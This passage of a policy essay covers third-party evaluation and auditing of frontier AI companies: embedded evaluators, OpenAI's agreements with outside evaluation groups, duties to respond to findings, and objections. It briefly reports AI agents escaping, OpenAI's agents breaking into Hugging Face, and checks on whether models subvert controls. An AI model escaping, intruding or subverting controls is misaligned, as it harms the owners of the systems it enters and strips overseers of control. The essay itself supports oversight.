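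Evaluators who spoke to NPR were less comfortable with the relationship. They faced a lopsided balance of power and possible conflicts of interest, and they also had doubts about their own methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, thought it was very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test's particular settings. Given these doubts, developers who wait for more evidence aren't always being evasive.

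### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, after AI agents escaped, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host independent evaluators and give them access similar to that of employees. Charnock and colleagues call this an embedded assessment. An evaluator on site can ask the engineer who knows the system about a surprising result, and can examine controls that the company would never send outside.

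The terms of an earlier visit to OpenAI limited what outside investigators could examine. METR and Redwood Research had six days on site to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt described as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

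On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months. Among other claims, they will check whether OpenAI's models have attempted to subvert controls during internal use, which is close to a measure Chan and colleagues proposed for tracking research automation. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined.

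Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview and approves in advance what Transluce can see. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. thezvi agrees that the terms fall short of employee-like access, but welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily. The publication terms improve on those for GPT-5, when OpenAI decided which excerpts went into its card. However, the agreements still cover what the evaluators may publish more fully than what OpenAI must do about their findings.

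### A duty to respond

Charnock and colleagues propose a procedure to fill that gap. Evaluators would work in the company continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter, including any recommendations the company had not yet addressed. A named senior employee would be accountable for the response. The company would publish which recommendations it intended to adopt, a plan for adopting them, and regular progress reports. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government agency if the company still failed to deal with them.

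Under this procedure, a developer could still reject a recommendation, but it would have to list the rejection. It would also have to list any fixes it made privately, so researchers repeating the Belfer study could tell the two apart.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader proposal. Auditors would use confidential records and interviews to check a company's safety claims and to judge its systems and practices as a whole. The paper defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and would be the baseline for all frontier developers. The most advanced companies would soon aim for the second, in which auditors rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

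Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to define metrics and criteria themselves instead of accepting the company's. This goes further than the audits in Illinois law, which check whether a developer follows its own protocols. Third-party indicators could then influence decisions that developers now make with internal ones, although the company would still decide whether to release the model unless a law said otherwise.

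To keep auditors honest, the proposal includes disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor. A non-profit body, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board that Congress created after Enron collapsed, would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Governments could encourage participation by requiring audits of companies that sell AI to public agencies.

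Both groups cite industries in which outsiders already inspect companies' premises. Charnock and colleagues point to nuclear power, banking, meat production and the manufacture of food and drugs. Casper and colleagues compared evaluation organisations with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* cites Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which grew out of steam boiler inspection. The comparison is limited because bank examiners and meat inspectors have a legal right to enter, whereas AI evaluators mostly enter by invitation. Copying an inspection procedure without that right would leave out much of what makes it work.

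Casper helped write all three academic papers among these proposals, and staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. These contributors know the problems first-hand, but evaluation organisations would gain work and influence if governments required audits.

### Objections to audits and response duties

AI evaluators still disagree about what their tests measure, unlike boiler inspectors, who know what makes a boiler explode. The AI Security Institute considers the science too immature for outside tests to certify that a system is safe. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point in its title. An evaluator could have full access for a year and still not know whether a low rate of bad behaviour in tests will hold in use. This uncertainty is a good argument against certification, but a weaker one against a duty to respond, which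 only requires the company to explain its decision about a particular finding.

Audits may also reassure people without protecting them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the harms that affect people most and do more to protect companies than the public. A developer facing a lawsuit could cite a clean audit as evidence of care even if the auditor had never examined the alleged harm. Requiring auditors to state what they did not test would help only if courts and customers read those statements.

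The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* rejects these regimes because they let companies proceed until an outsider shows that a system is dangerous. It would instead require companies to prove safety first. A duty to respond to outside findings would leave the burden of proof where it is, since it would apply only after an evaluator finds a problem. But evaluators can't yet prove that a model is safe, so strictly requiring proof would amount to a ban on frontier models. Someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is high may consider that a reason to require it.

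OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that includes third-party audits, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that these audits and other central requirements depend on prerequisites that the plan doesn't state. Companies worry that evaluators will see trade secrets or uncover misconduct that leads to lawsuits, and hosting evaluators takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work and using standard contracts.

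A duty to respond could reduce the number of findings. If a company had to publish a plan for every finding but could still choose its evaluators, it would have a reason to invite fewer of them or to pick ones who find little. The duty raises the loss *L* from a bad result in the inequality for adoption, but leaves the company free to avoid the test. Lawmakers could prevent this by also introducing a right of access, or by letting someone other than the developer choose the evaluator.
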